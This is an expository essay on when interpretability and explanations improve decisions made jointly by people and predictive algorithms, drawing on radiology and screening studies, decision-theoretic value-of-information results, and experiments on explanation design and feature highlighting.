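# The value of interpretability when people and algorithms decide together

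## The decision problem and what transparency can change

Interpretability, or transparency, is the degree to which a person can understand how an algorithm reaches its outputs. Hospitals, banks, courts and police forces use predictive algorithms to inform decisions that a person formally makes. They can pay to make an algorithm easier to understand, for example by buying a simpler one, showing an explanation next to each recommendation, or teaching staff where it tends to fail. Whether this spending improves decisions is a separate question from how good the algorithm is. Research on this question draws on decision theory and on experiments with professionals at work, a large share of them radiologists.

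Breast cancer screening has every part of the decision problem. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a study of three radiologists in Sweden who read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had a cancer diagnosis within two years. The radiologists read the set unaided, then read it again six weeks later with a commercial algorithm. The algorithm gave each mammogram a score from 0 to 100, with 40 as the threshold between negative and positive, and marked suspicious spots in the image.

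In decision theory, the woman's true condition is called the state, and nobody in the reading room can observe it. The action is to recall her for further tests or to send her a letter with the all-clear. The two possible errors are a missed cancer and a false alarm, and each carries a loss. The score and the marks are the algorithm's output. Private information is what the radiologist knows and the algorithm does not. When the hospital first screened these women, its radiologists could see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. The algorithm in the later study had neither, and nor did the study's own readers, so the human side of the comparison is weaker than it would be in a clinic. Researchers can measure how much such knowledge matters by withholding it. An experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays varied their access to both the patient's clinical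 history and the algorithm. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses data from that experiment.

Someone also has the authority to make the final decision. The radiologists had it in the Swedish reader study, but an organisation can divide it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, the algorithm's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram.

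Formal authority is a poor guide to who decides in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an algorithm for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the algorithm is right, or they may have stopped checking, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) provides clearer evidence from an experiment with 92 radiologists. They were free to ignore the algorithm's suggestions, but they rated mammograms correctly 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

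The losses from the two errors are far from equal. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, put the malpractice payment for a missed breast cancer close to $1 million per litigated case, and the follow-up care after a false positive at about $1,200. Not every missed cancer reaches a court, so the ratio between those sums is no price list, but the weights do decide which arrangement looks best. In the Swedish study the radiologists alone missed 72 cancers and recalled 124 healthy women. With the algorithm they missed 95 and recalled 53. The algorithm alone, at its preset threshold, missed 118 and flagged 15. If every error counts the same, the algorithm alone comes first with 133 errors, ahead of the pair with 148 and the radiologists with 196. Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that a missed cancer weighs ten times as much as a false alarm. The losses are then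 844 for the radiologists, 1,003 for the pair and 1,195 for the algorithm, which is exactly the reverse order. (Neither order carries over to a clinic, since half the women in this sample had cancer and in ordinary screening fewer than one in a hundred do.)

### Four arrangements

An organisation that owns an algorithm can let the person decide alone, let the algorithm decide alone, give the person the output of an opaque algorithm, or give the person the output together with some means of understanding it. Write P, A, O and T for the expected losses under these arrangements, in that order. Then:

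- value of having the opaque algorithm at the person's side = P − O
- value of transparency = O − T, before the cost of providing it

Many studies report only the sum of the two, P − T, which can be large even when the value of transparency is zero. The MASAI trial is the best evidence that a screening algorithm helps. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that screening found 80.5% of cancers with the algorithm and 73.8% without it, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers 463,094 women in Germany, reports 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women with the algorithm and 5.7 without it, though the radiologists chose when to use it. In MASAI the algorithm also marked suspicious findings, and no group of radiologists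 worked with its scores alone, so the trial cannot show what the marks contributed.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all four arrangements. Six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in sets of 60 photographs.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
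| Ophthalmologist alone | 61.1% | 15.2 s |
| Algorithm alone | 75% (fixed by the choice of images) | – |
| Ophthalmologist with the algorithm's prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 15.9 s |
| The same, with boxes around the suspicious regions | 78.6% | 11.7 s |

The algorithm raised the ophthalmologists' accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. Transparency added 2.8 points, which is well within the noise for a study of this size. On images of mild disease, accuracy was 61.7% without the boxes and 73.3% with them; on healthy eyes, it was 84.2% without them and 81.7% with them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the saving in time was. An organisation that puts a monetary value on its doctors' time might pay for the boxes for that reason alone.

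O − T leaves out how the person and algorithm together compare with the algorithm alone. In the table, the ophthalmologists with the opaque algorithm did barely better than the algorithm would have done without them. Complementarity, where person and algorithm together beat the better of the two alone, has to be established each time. It was absent from the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, where the suggestions were right for 73% of breasts and the radiologists for 64%. An explanation could have improved those radiologists' accuracy by several points and still left them less accurate than the algorithm.

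A second omission is that Djoumessi and colleagues compared the same algorithm with and without its explanations, whereas a hospital would compare the transparent algorithm with the best opaque one on sale. Their transparent network scored 90.6% on the main test set and their conventional opaque network 91.4%, a small difference that still counts against the transparent one.

### Three things that go by the name of transparency

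*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight types of transparency, distinguished by who wants it and for what purpose. A coarser division is enough for studying the quality of decisions.

An algorithm may be simple enough to inspect. The one in the eye study cuts each photograph into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, scores every patch for signs of disease and averages the scores, so a doctor can see which patches produced the result. In mammography, AsymMirai estimates the risk of cancer from local differences between the left and right breasts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) highlights that clinicians already reason with this idea. An algorithm made of simple parts can still be hard to understand as a whole. HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to forecast reoffending, consists of ordinary decision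 trees, but *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) counts nearly 4.5 million decision points in it.

An explanation of a single output sometimes comes from the algorithm's own workings, as with the boxes in the eye study. More often, a separate procedure runs on top of an opaque algorithm and draws a heatmap of the regions that seem to have influenced the output. These heatmaps can misrepresent what the algorithm relied on. Pesapane and colleagues cite a benchmark that checked whether the heatmap's peak fell inside the box a radiologist had drawn around the lesion. Three common methods scored between 0.30 and 0.41, where 1 would mean a hit every time. However, a miss has two possible causes. The map may misdescribe the algorithm, which makes it worthless, or the algorithm may have relied on something other than the lesion, in which case the map is a useful warning.

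Another form of transparency is a statement of where an algorithm is strong or weak. For the algorithm in the Swedish study, the statement could be that it flags 69% of cancers and clears 96% of healthy women at the preset threshold. This stretches the definition of transparency, since it describes the algorithm's track record and not how it works, but it is directly relevant to deciding when to overrule the algorithm. There is little evidence that such information changes what radiologists do. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, a simulated study of lung nodules, found that neither the type of introductory tutorial nor the type of output significantly changed the radiologists' assessments. With only 140 assessments, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

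Studies differ on whether a confidence figure counts as transparency. Djoumessi and colleagues gave one to the ophthalmologists in the opaque arrangement, whereas Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) treat it as part of transparency in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*. Their four radiologists classified 75.0% of breast lesions correctly unaided, 75.3% with a heatmap, and 77.8% with a heatmap, prediction and confidence figure together. The radiologists never saw the prediction on its own, so the prediction alone could explain the gain from 75.3% to 77.8%.

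### Measures of the gain

Expected loss is the sum of each error's probability times the loss assigned to it. In a hypothetical example, there are two missed cancers and 30 false alarms per 1,000 women. If each missed cancer has a loss of 500 and each false alarm a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.03 per woman.

An average can hide a catastrophe, which is why insurers look at tail risk. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. As an illustration, let a hospital lose $1 million to errors in 95 years out of 100 and $10 million in each of the other five: its expected yearly loss is $1.45 million and its tail risk at the 5% level is $10 million. The two can move in opposite directions. An explanation that trims the ordinary years to $0.8 million and swells the bad ones to $12 million lowers expected loss to $1.36 million, so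 its value is positive on one measure and negative on the other. In a mammography case study, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki found that the threshold with the best accuracy carried up to four times the tail risk of the threshold that minimises CVaR.

The value of information is the gain in expected payoff for an ideal decision-maker who sees a signal before acting. Suppose, again for illustration, that a woman has a 10% chance of cancer, and that the loss is 100 for a miss and 20 for a false alarm. The expected loss is 10 without recall and 18 with it, so without more information the better choice is not to recall her. A perfect test would reduce the loss from 10 to zero, so it is worth 10. Suppose instead that she gets an explanation that moves the chance of cancer to either 5% or 15%. Recall has the lower expected loss only when the chance exceeds one in six, so she is not recalled in either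 case, and the explanation has no value even if it is accurate.

An ideal decision-maker can always ignore a signal, so they are never worse off for seeing it, at least when nobody else changes their behaviour in response. Actual people can misread a signal or rely on it too much, so transparency can leave them worse off.

The last concept, curvature, describes how the benefit grows with the amount of transparency. A concave benefit has diminishing returns, so three successive units might cut the loss by 8, 4 and 2. A convex benefit has increasing returns, such as 2, 4 and 8. Both total 14, but if each unit costs 3, an organisation should buy two units in the concave case and all three in the convex one. In the convex case, a pilot with a single unit would cost 1 more than it saved, and the organisation might well give up.

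### How transparency reaches a decision

Transparency can change a decision in four ways. It can provide new information about the case, such as when a mark on a mammogram helps a radiologist notice a cluster of calcifications she had overlooked. It can expose an error, because a heatmap that peaks over a skin fold is a reason to distrust the accompanying score. It can shift attention from the rest of the image to the marked region, or away from the image altogether. It can also change how much the person delegates, since a radiologist who knows that the algorithm performs poorly on dense breasts can read those mammograms herself and accept its output on the others.

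Each of these routes can also make decisions worse. People who look for the algorithm's errors also overrule some of its correct outputs, and a misplaced mark draws attention away from the tumour. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, one group saw only the algorithm's suggestion, a second also saw a heatmap, and a third also saw both a heatmap and a chart of case attributes. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly. The attributes could hardly have affected the result, since participants opened them for longer than two seconds in only 9% of cases. Participants did use the heatmaps, but a senior radiologist had drawn them by hand for a simulated algorithm, so they could not show how a real algorithm had gone wrong.

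People want transparency for several reasons, and O − T measures only one of them, better decisions. Transparency can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists were more willing to adopt a simulated cancer-staging tool with any of three kinds of explanation than without one, but this doesn't show whether they would have staged cancers more accurately. Weller adds that a faithful explanation lets people challenge a credit decision or a criminal sentence, and lets investigators assign liability after an accident. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* goes further and defends transparency as a background right, because without it individuals could hardly tell whether an authority had respected their other rights. On that view, a bank may owe a rejected applicant its reasons even if giving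 them never changes a lending decision.

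## What an explanation can tell a decision-maker

Decision theory can put a value on an explanation, as it can on any other signal. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) do this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* by asking how much an explanation could improve an ideal agent's decisions, and then how much of that improvement people achieve.

Their framework starts from a decision task, which consists of possible states and actions, a prior probability for each state, and a utility for each combination of action and state. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one has a fixed utility between 0 and 1, whatever the patient's condition. If that utility is 0.5, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 50%.

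The ideal agent sees a signal V before acting, such as an X-ray, a risk score or a heatmap. It knows how often each value of the signal occurs with each state, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The benchmark R(V) is the utility that this agent earns on average:

R(V) = the average, over the values v that V can take, of the highest expected utility that any action offers given v

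Without a signal, the agent takes the single best action under the prior and earns R(∅). The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅). A higher R is better because R measures a gain, unlike P, A, O and T, which were losses.

Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease, and that an X-ray splits patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and the other with 10%. Without the X-ray, the best policy is never to order a biopsy, which gives an average payoff of 0.5. With it, the agent orders biopsies only for the high-risk group, where the average payoff is 0.7, while the payoff in the other group stays at 0.5. R(V) is then 0.6, so the X-ray is worth 0.1 per patient.

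Nobody who sees only V can average more than R(V), because the ideal agent could copy whatever rule that person follows. Researchers can therefore use R as an upper bound on human performance without assuming that people reason like the ideal agent.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Heatmaps, importance scores and lists of similar past cases are all explanations computed from an algorithm's inputs and output. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that such explanations have no value to an ideal agent who already sees the inputs and output.

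The proof uses the idea of garbling, which dates to the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. A signal W is a garbling of V if someone who has V could produce W from it, perhaps by adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the state. The argument has four steps.

1. If W is a garbling of V, then R(V) is at least as high as R(W). An agent who has V can always manufacture W and act on that, so having V can't be worse. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the general form: every Bayesian agent prefers the original signal to the garbled one, in any decision problem.
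2. An agent who has X, Ŷ and Z can throw Z away. So X and Ŷ are a garbling of all three, and R(X, Ŷ, Z) ≥ R(X, Ŷ).
3. An agent who has X and Ŷ can compute Z and add it. So all three are also a garbling of X and Ŷ, and R(X, Ŷ) ≥ R(X, Ŷ, Z).
4. Both inequalities hold only if the two benchmarks are equal.

By the same reasoning, the algorithm's output adds nothing for an ideal agent that sees everything the algorithm used. The agent can work out Ŷ for itself, so R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). For example, an ideal radiologist would gain nothing from a screening algorithm that looks only at the mammogram, or from an explanation of it.

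The theorem relies on an agent that knows the full joint distribution of signals and states, which no doctor does, and that computes without effort or error. The boxes in the eye study by Djoumessi and colleagues came from the same photographs the ophthalmologists were looking at, so they contained nothing new in this sense, yet the doctors worked faster with them. The theorem also requires that Z depend only on X, Ŷ and noise unrelated to the state. If a hospital's "explanation" includes a fact from the patient's record that the doctor hasn't seen, it is partly new data and can be valuable to anyone.

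An explanation can therefore improve a decision only if the person lacks some of the inputs or cannot fully use the ones they have.

### When the person lacks an input

In a hypothetical example, half of all patients have a disease, and two independent cues, A and B, are each correct 80% of the time. The doctor sees cue B. The algorithm reports "yes" or "no" based on either A or B, with equal probability, and the doctor doesn't know which. For one patient, cue B indicates the disease and the algorithm reports "yes".

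An 80% reliable cue comes up yes four times as often in patients with the disease as in patients without it, so each independent yes multiplies the odds of disease by four. The odds start at 1 to 1. If the algorithm used A, the doctor has two independent yeses, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability of disease is 0.94. If it used B, she has the same yes twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.80.

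If she doesn't know whether the algorithm read A or repeated B, she has to average over both possibilities. When B is yes, the algorithm reports yes with probability 0.9 for a patient with the disease (0.5 from repeating B, plus 0.4 from reading A) and 0.6 for a patient without it (0.5 plus 0.1). A yes from the algorithm therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 1.5, raising them from 4:1 to 6:1, which is a probability of 0.86.

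Now suppose treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 0.90. Without the explanation, the doctor never treats anyone. With it, she treats when both cues are a yes and the algorithm used A. About 170 of every 1,000 patients meet these conditions, of whom 160 have the disease and 10 do not. A threshold of 0.90 implies that treating a healthy patient does nine times as much harm as treating a sick one does good, so the net gain is 160 − (9 × 10) = 70, in units of the benefit to one sick patient.

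As with the decision to recall a woman after screening, the explanation has value only if it can change the action. Learning the source of a double yes can change the doctor's action only when her threshold lies between 0.80 and 0.94. If the doctor could see cue A herself, the explanation would have no value at any threshold, because she would already know whether she had two independent yeses.

The source alone gives no information about the patient, because a coin flip chose it. It is useful only when combined with the doctor's cue and the algorithm's report. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the state depends on whether two random bits differ. Together the bits determine the state, though neither bit alone is informative. Researchers who score an explanation by how well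 it predicts the outcome on its own will miss this kind of value. Guo, Ustun and Hullman make the same point about a statement of an algorithm's accuracy, which can't distinguish one case from another but may lead people to make better use of what they privately know.

Experiments suggest that it helps people to learn what an algorithm has already taken into account. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to mix the algorithm's number with their own, which counted the shared information twice and gave less weight to what only they knew. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which features the algorithm used but nothing else about how it worked, and their error fell by 25%. A third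 experiment steered participants towards adjusting the algorithm's predictions only for their private information, and error fell by 34%. A company could give that advice without explaining how the algorithm works, provided its staff can tell which of their information the algorithm lacks.

### When the person cannot fully use the inputs

A radiologist reading a mammogram has all of the algorithm's inputs but can't extract all the information in them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish several ways a decision-maker can fall short of the ideal agent, and an explanation would have to serve a different purpose in each.

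A *misinformed* agent effectively sees a garbled version of the inputs, such as an image in which she misses faint patterns. An explanation helps if she can learn how it relates to the disease more easily than she can learn how the raw image does. Whether she can has to be tested, and reading an explanation also takes attention.

A *misoptimising* agent has the right probabilities but doesn't reliably choose the best action, because she lacks time or computing power. An explanation can help her judge whether the algorithm's output is correct, and so when to adopt it. One shortcut is to check whether the explanation marks as important the same features she would have. This works as long as her own sense of what matters is sound, but it will also lead her to reject outputs that are correct for reasons she hadn't thought of.

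An *uninformed* agent knows nothing about how the inputs or the algorithm's outputs relate to the state. He has no basis for judging an explanation, so a heatmap doesn't help him. He needs a direct statement about the outcome, such as the probability that this output is correct. The same heatmap may therefore help a specialist but not a trainee who studies it just as carefully.

### Three values of an explanation

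Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities, which they recommend estimating in order:

- **Theoretic value** = R(X) − R(∅). This is the gain from making perfect use of the inputs, compared with knowing only the prior.
- **Human-complementary value** = R(X) − R(H), where H is the decision that the person makes without the explanation. This is the part of the gain that people's own decisions don't already capture.
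- **Behavioural value** = the average utility that people achieve with the explanation minus what they achieve without it.

The definition of the theoretic value deliberately leaves out explanations. By the garbling result, an explanation can at most help someone use the information already in X. If perfect use of X would barely improve on deciding from the prior alone, no explanation is worth testing on that task.

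R(H) is the score an ideal agent would achieve by seeing only people's decisions, which can differ from the score people achieve themselves. A doctor who was always wrong would have a terrible score but a perfect R(H), since the agent could reverse her decisions. The human-complementary value therefore measures the information missing from people's decisions and ignores how badly they use the information they have.

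If doctors have private information that is not in X, the benchmark R(X) is too low to serve as the ceiling. The proposed remedy is to add the doctors' unaided decisions to the algorithm's inputs and recompute the benchmark. If it rises, the higher value is the ceiling.

The behavioural value is the value of transparency, O − T, in terms of gains. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by always taking the best action under the prior. In that case, telling them the prior would be simpler.

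The worked example on chest X-rays uses hospital records in which two blood tests determine whether the patient has cardiac dysfunction, and it sets the score for no biopsy at 0.5. The theoretic value is about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so an explanation could help. The researchers then measured what four kinds of explanation would be worth to an ideal agent who saw nothing else. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, score how important each input is to the output. The other two show the most similar past case with the same predicted label or with the opposite one. The past cases were worth more than the importance scores, but all four kinds were worth far less than 0.12.

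The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the human decisions had captured almost none of the available gain. This should not count against radiologists, because none of them had made a biopsy decision. The researchers used a rule to infer decisions from the written reports, then scored them against blood tests that the reports were not written to predict. The result also depends on the payoff, which gives no value to information that never moves the probability past 50%. Guo, Wu and colleagues analysed records from the same source with a score that rewards any improvement in the estimated probability, and found that the reports added information to all five neural networks they tried.

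Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed two earlier experiments with human participants. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to the algorithm raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about a review, so most of the benefit from the real ones may not have depended on which words were marked. Participants may have read more carefully, or followed the algorithm more readily because its advice seemed to come with reasons.

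The ceiling in this task also looks doubtful. People's unaided decisions were worth about 0.1 more than the prior, which the researchers put at a fifth of the theoretic value. The theoretic value would then be about 0.5, the maximum possible for a yes-or-no task scored on accuracy, and the ideal agent would be catching nearly every fake. When every text is unique, that agent can memorise the answers. The researchers group similar texts to prevent this, but the figure suggests that some of the problem remains or that they rounded loosely.

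In the other experiment, people classified product reviews as positive or negative. Explanations made almost no difference, with effects between 0 and +1 points for book reviews and between −2 and 0 for beer reviews. The only −2 effect came from showing the case for both answers. Its interval was −3 to −1, so it was probably a real loss. Almost none of the explanations contained information that people's own decisions lacked. The researchers argue that their framework would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, since most people can tell whether a review is favourable, but the researchers made the prediction after seeing the results.

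**Auditing a neural network.** The last demonstration is from mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal workings. The researchers trained one text-generating network on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to decide, from a prompt and the text that followed it, whether the network had been trained on toxic material. The explanation listed one to five of the most important features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can describe in words.

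For an ideal agent, the value of the list rose up to three features and then levelled off within about 4% of the ceiling. Measured accuracy didn't change with one or two features, then rose by 2, 3 and 4 points with three, four and five. The fourth and fifth features were therefore useful even though they added almost nothing for the ideal agent, and a trial that stopped at two features would have found no gain in accuracy. The decisions came from a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for human auditors, so it is hard to say whether people would also need at least three features to benefit.

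The garbling result doesn't clearly apply to this task, because the unknown state is a property of the algorithm. Two differently trained networks may process the same prompt differently even when they produce the same text. Inspecting the networks can then reveal something that can't be inferred from the prompt and the text. Auditors therefore have a reason to want transparency that doctors don't have, because a doctor's question is about the patient.

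### Explaining what the algorithm adds to the person's judgement

An ordinary explanation shows which features drove the output, but the person may already have taken those features into account. Guo, Wu and colleagues designed an explanation that focuses on what the person is missing.

The new method, ILIV-SHAP, builds on SHAP, which divides the gap between an output and the average output among the input features. SHAP calculates each feature's share by averaging the change that the feature makes across all combinations of the other features. ILIV-SHAP uses the same procedure to divide the payoff that an ideal agent who already knew the person's judgement would gain from the algorithm's output. A feature gets a high score when it contributes something useful that people's judgements don't reflect. To compute the scores, the researchers first had to collect judgements from people working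 without the algorithm, and an organisation would have to do the same.

They tested the method on 421 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised the estimates after seeing an algorithm's predictions. Each house had six features, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values, so that participants could hardly interpret them. One algorithm used all six features and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the six-feature algorithm's inputs to make the two almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%. The important remaining difference was that the six-feature algorithm used information that the participants did not have.

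Participants saw the prediction alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and highlights on the features that scored high on ILIV-SHAP. The table shows how many percentage points their average error fell between the first and second estimates.

| Algorithm | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

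SHAP on its own was no better than no explanation, with either algorithm. The highlights raised performance by about one point when the algorithm used information that people didn't have, but lowered it by about one point in the four-feature condition, where the algorithm used only what people could already see. The researchers emphasise the gain and do not report a separate test of the loss, but the 95% intervals with highlights (4.80 to 5.83) and without any explanation (5.90 to 6.76) don't overlap.

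It isn't clear why the highlights did harm. They suggested that the algorithm had something to add in the marked features, but it had less to add in the four-feature condition. Participants in that condition also ended up closer to the algorithm's predictions than those who saw no explanation. This would fit with excessive deference, although extreme estimates strongly affect that measure.

The first row of the table is good evidence for the theory. Without an explanation, participants did no better with the six-feature algorithm than with the four-feature one, even though its predictions gave them more new information. They benefited from the extra information only when the highlights showed them where it was. Averaged over all three kinds of explanation, the two algorithms did not differ significantly (6.24 against 5.96 points, p = 0.555).

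The gain from the highlights was statistically significant compared with both SHAP (p = 0.002) and no explanation (p = 0.010). Those p-values are probably too small, because they match a calculation that treats every estimate as independent, although each participant made 12. The highlights also did better in a separate regression that allows for differences between participants. A bigger limitation is that the researchers built the missing knowledge into the task by disguising two features, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. In a hospital, nobody knows beforehand which features the doctors are failing to use, and the doctors will also have private information.

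An organisation can still use the underlying measure to check whether there is anything to explain. Guo, Wu and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The algorithm's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their revised judgements contained only 30%, so they left more than half of the value in the predictions unused. The analysis also indicates that people overlooked whether a face flickered. This information would have added more to their judgements than to the algorithm's, so pointing out the flicker might help them.

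The measure is cruder as a forecast of how much people will improve. In a dataset of four other tasks, the algorithm's predictions had the most to add in judging art, where people also improved the most. But they had less to add in a task about cities than in one about census data, even though people's squared error fell by 0.034 in the cities task and only 0.014 in the census task.

The same approach works in the opposite direction, from the person to the algorithm. *ComplLLM* (2026) considers a supervisor who receives a recommendation and also has their own material, such as clinical notes. It trains a language model to extract the signals in that material that would add the most to the recommendation. This helps the person find their private information and requires no explanation of the algorithm.

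### Showing a few features and leaving out the rest

Case files are often too long to read in full. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that highlights features of a case instead of recommending a decision. From all the features, it selects at most a fixed number, k, to show to a reader, who infers the rest and then decides. The algorithm and the reader have the same objective. The selected features contain no information beyond what is in the file, so they add nothing for a reader who has time to read all of it. For other readers, an advantage of these features is that they are facts the reader can check.

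The choice of which facts to show can also be informative. If a recruiter's summary of an application leaves out the exam results, a *sophisticated* reader infers something about them from the omission. A *naive* reader takes the displayed facts at face value and assumes the missing ones are typical of applications with those facts. Guo and Spiess show that the best design for one type of reader can be terrible for the other.

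Suppose a file has two entries. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9 (any odd number would work in place of 9), and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show only one entry, the reader has to guess both, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose the algorithm shows the first entry if the sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first entry is 0 knows that the sum is odd, so the second must be 9. The same reasoning works in the other three cases, so the loss is always zero.

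A naive reader who sees only the first entry guesses 4.5 for the second, for a loss of 20.25. If he sees only the second, he guesses 0.5 for the first, for a loss of 0.25. Each case happens half the time, so his average loss under the clever rule is 10.25. That is 41 times the 0.25 he would lose under the simple rule of always showing the second entry. The other reader loses nothing under the clever rule.

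Designing for the naive reader can also leave a sophisticated reader worse off. If each entry is either 0 or 9, always showing the first is as good as any other rule for the naive reader, and leaves him with an average loss of 20.25. The sophisticated reader does no better under that rule, because she learns nothing from which entry is shown. Her loss would be zero under a rule that shows the first entry when the two match and the second when they differ.

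Designing explanations for a sophisticated reader is also harder than designing them for a naive one. A sophisticated reader interprets a message by considering all the other cases in which the algorithm would have sent it, so the designer has to sort every possible case into messages at once. Guo and Spiess prove that this is NP-hard even when the algorithm shows a single yes-or-no feature, which means that no known method solves it efficiently as the problem grows. For a naive reader, the designer can take each case separately, try every set of up to k features and keep the best one, which is feasible when k is small.

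Showing a naive reader less can be better. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, at most one of which is 1, and the three possible combinations are equally likely. When both are 0, showing that the first is 0 leads a naive reader to guess 0.5 for the second, for a loss of 0.25. If the algorithm shows nothing, he guesses one third for each, and the loss is 0.22. A sophisticated reader who knew that the algorithm always shows a 1 when there is one would infer from an empty display that both features are 0. An ideal decision-maker is never worse off for seeing a signal, but a naive reader can be, because he ignores part of what he sees.

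Guo and Spiess also simulated naive readers of data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. They measured a loss that combined errors about a home's value with errors about its other features, scaled so that showing nothing gave a loss of 1. Showing the best single feature for all homes left a loss of 0.76, while choosing one feature for each home left 0.39. With ten features, the losses were 0.39 and 0.16. Showing all 43 features left 0.24, which was worse than showing ten chosen for each home. The lowest loss, 0.13, came from a rule that stopped when another feature would have misled the reader, typically after 25 features.

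These figures are too favourable to tailored selection. The algorithm in the simulation had access to each home's market value. It was not allowed to display that value, but it picked the features that would bring the reader's guess closest to it. A reader with all 43 features already predicts the value about as well as those features permit, so any lower loss has to come from the algorithm's access to the value. A real valuation tool would have to estimate the value. The simulation shows how much an algorithm with access to the true value could convey through its choice of features, but it doesn't establish that hiding features from a home buyer would help.

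Sophistication wasn't always an advantage in the simulation either. On artificial data that matched the reader's beliefs, with one tailored feature shown, the sophisticated reader's loss was 0.34 and the naive reader's was 0.42. On the real homes, the sophisticated reader did worse, with a loss of 0.44 compared with 0.39. Guo and Spiess attribute this reversal to the mismatch between the real housing market and the statistical assumptions behind the reader's inferences. Drawing inferences from the algorithm's selection helps only if the reader accurately understands how cases vary and how the algorithm chooses.

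Guo and Spiess advise designing for the naive reader. Such a design is easier to compute, and a sophisticated reader with accurate beliefs will do at least as well with it. The advice is harder to apply when readers have private information. For a sophisticated reader, they prove that the best design for someone with no private information is also the safest when the designer doesn't know what the reader knows, since any extra fact can only reduce her expected squared error. The proof doesn't cover naive readers, who misjudge the selection and may combine it badly with what they know. A hospital that highlights parts of a patient's file for its doctors would have to test the design on doctors who have also met the patient.

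## Catching the algorithm's errors and overruling its correct decisions

A person with the final say over a yes-or-no decision can change the result only by overruling the algorithm. Sometimes that corrects an error and sometimes it creates one. Transparency affects both, and three rates are enough to work out the net effect:

- p, the algorithm's error rate
- d, the catch rate, or the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that the person corrects
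- f, the false override rate, or the share of its correct outputs that the person replaces with wrong ones

The final decision is wrong if the algorithm errs and the person lets the error through, or if the algorithm is right and the person overrules it:

team error = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

If transparency changes d by Δd and f by Δf, it lowers team error by:

pΔd − (1 − p)Δf

When every error costs the same, this is the value of transparency, O − T.

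Suppose an explanation raises the catch rate from 0.30 to 0.50 and the false override rate from 0.02 to 0.04. Whether this is a good trade depends on the algorithm.

| Algorithm's error rate | Team error without the explanation | Team error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 6.3% |

With the weaker algorithm, the explanation lowers error by 2.4 percentage points. With the better one, it raises error by 0.9 points, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 and the explanation leads people to wrongly overrule more of them. The explanation breaks even when the algorithm's error rate is p = Δf / (Δd + Δf), which is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%. A hospital that upgrades its algorithm and keeps the old explanation could therefore find that the explanation now increases error, even if staff respond to it as they did before.

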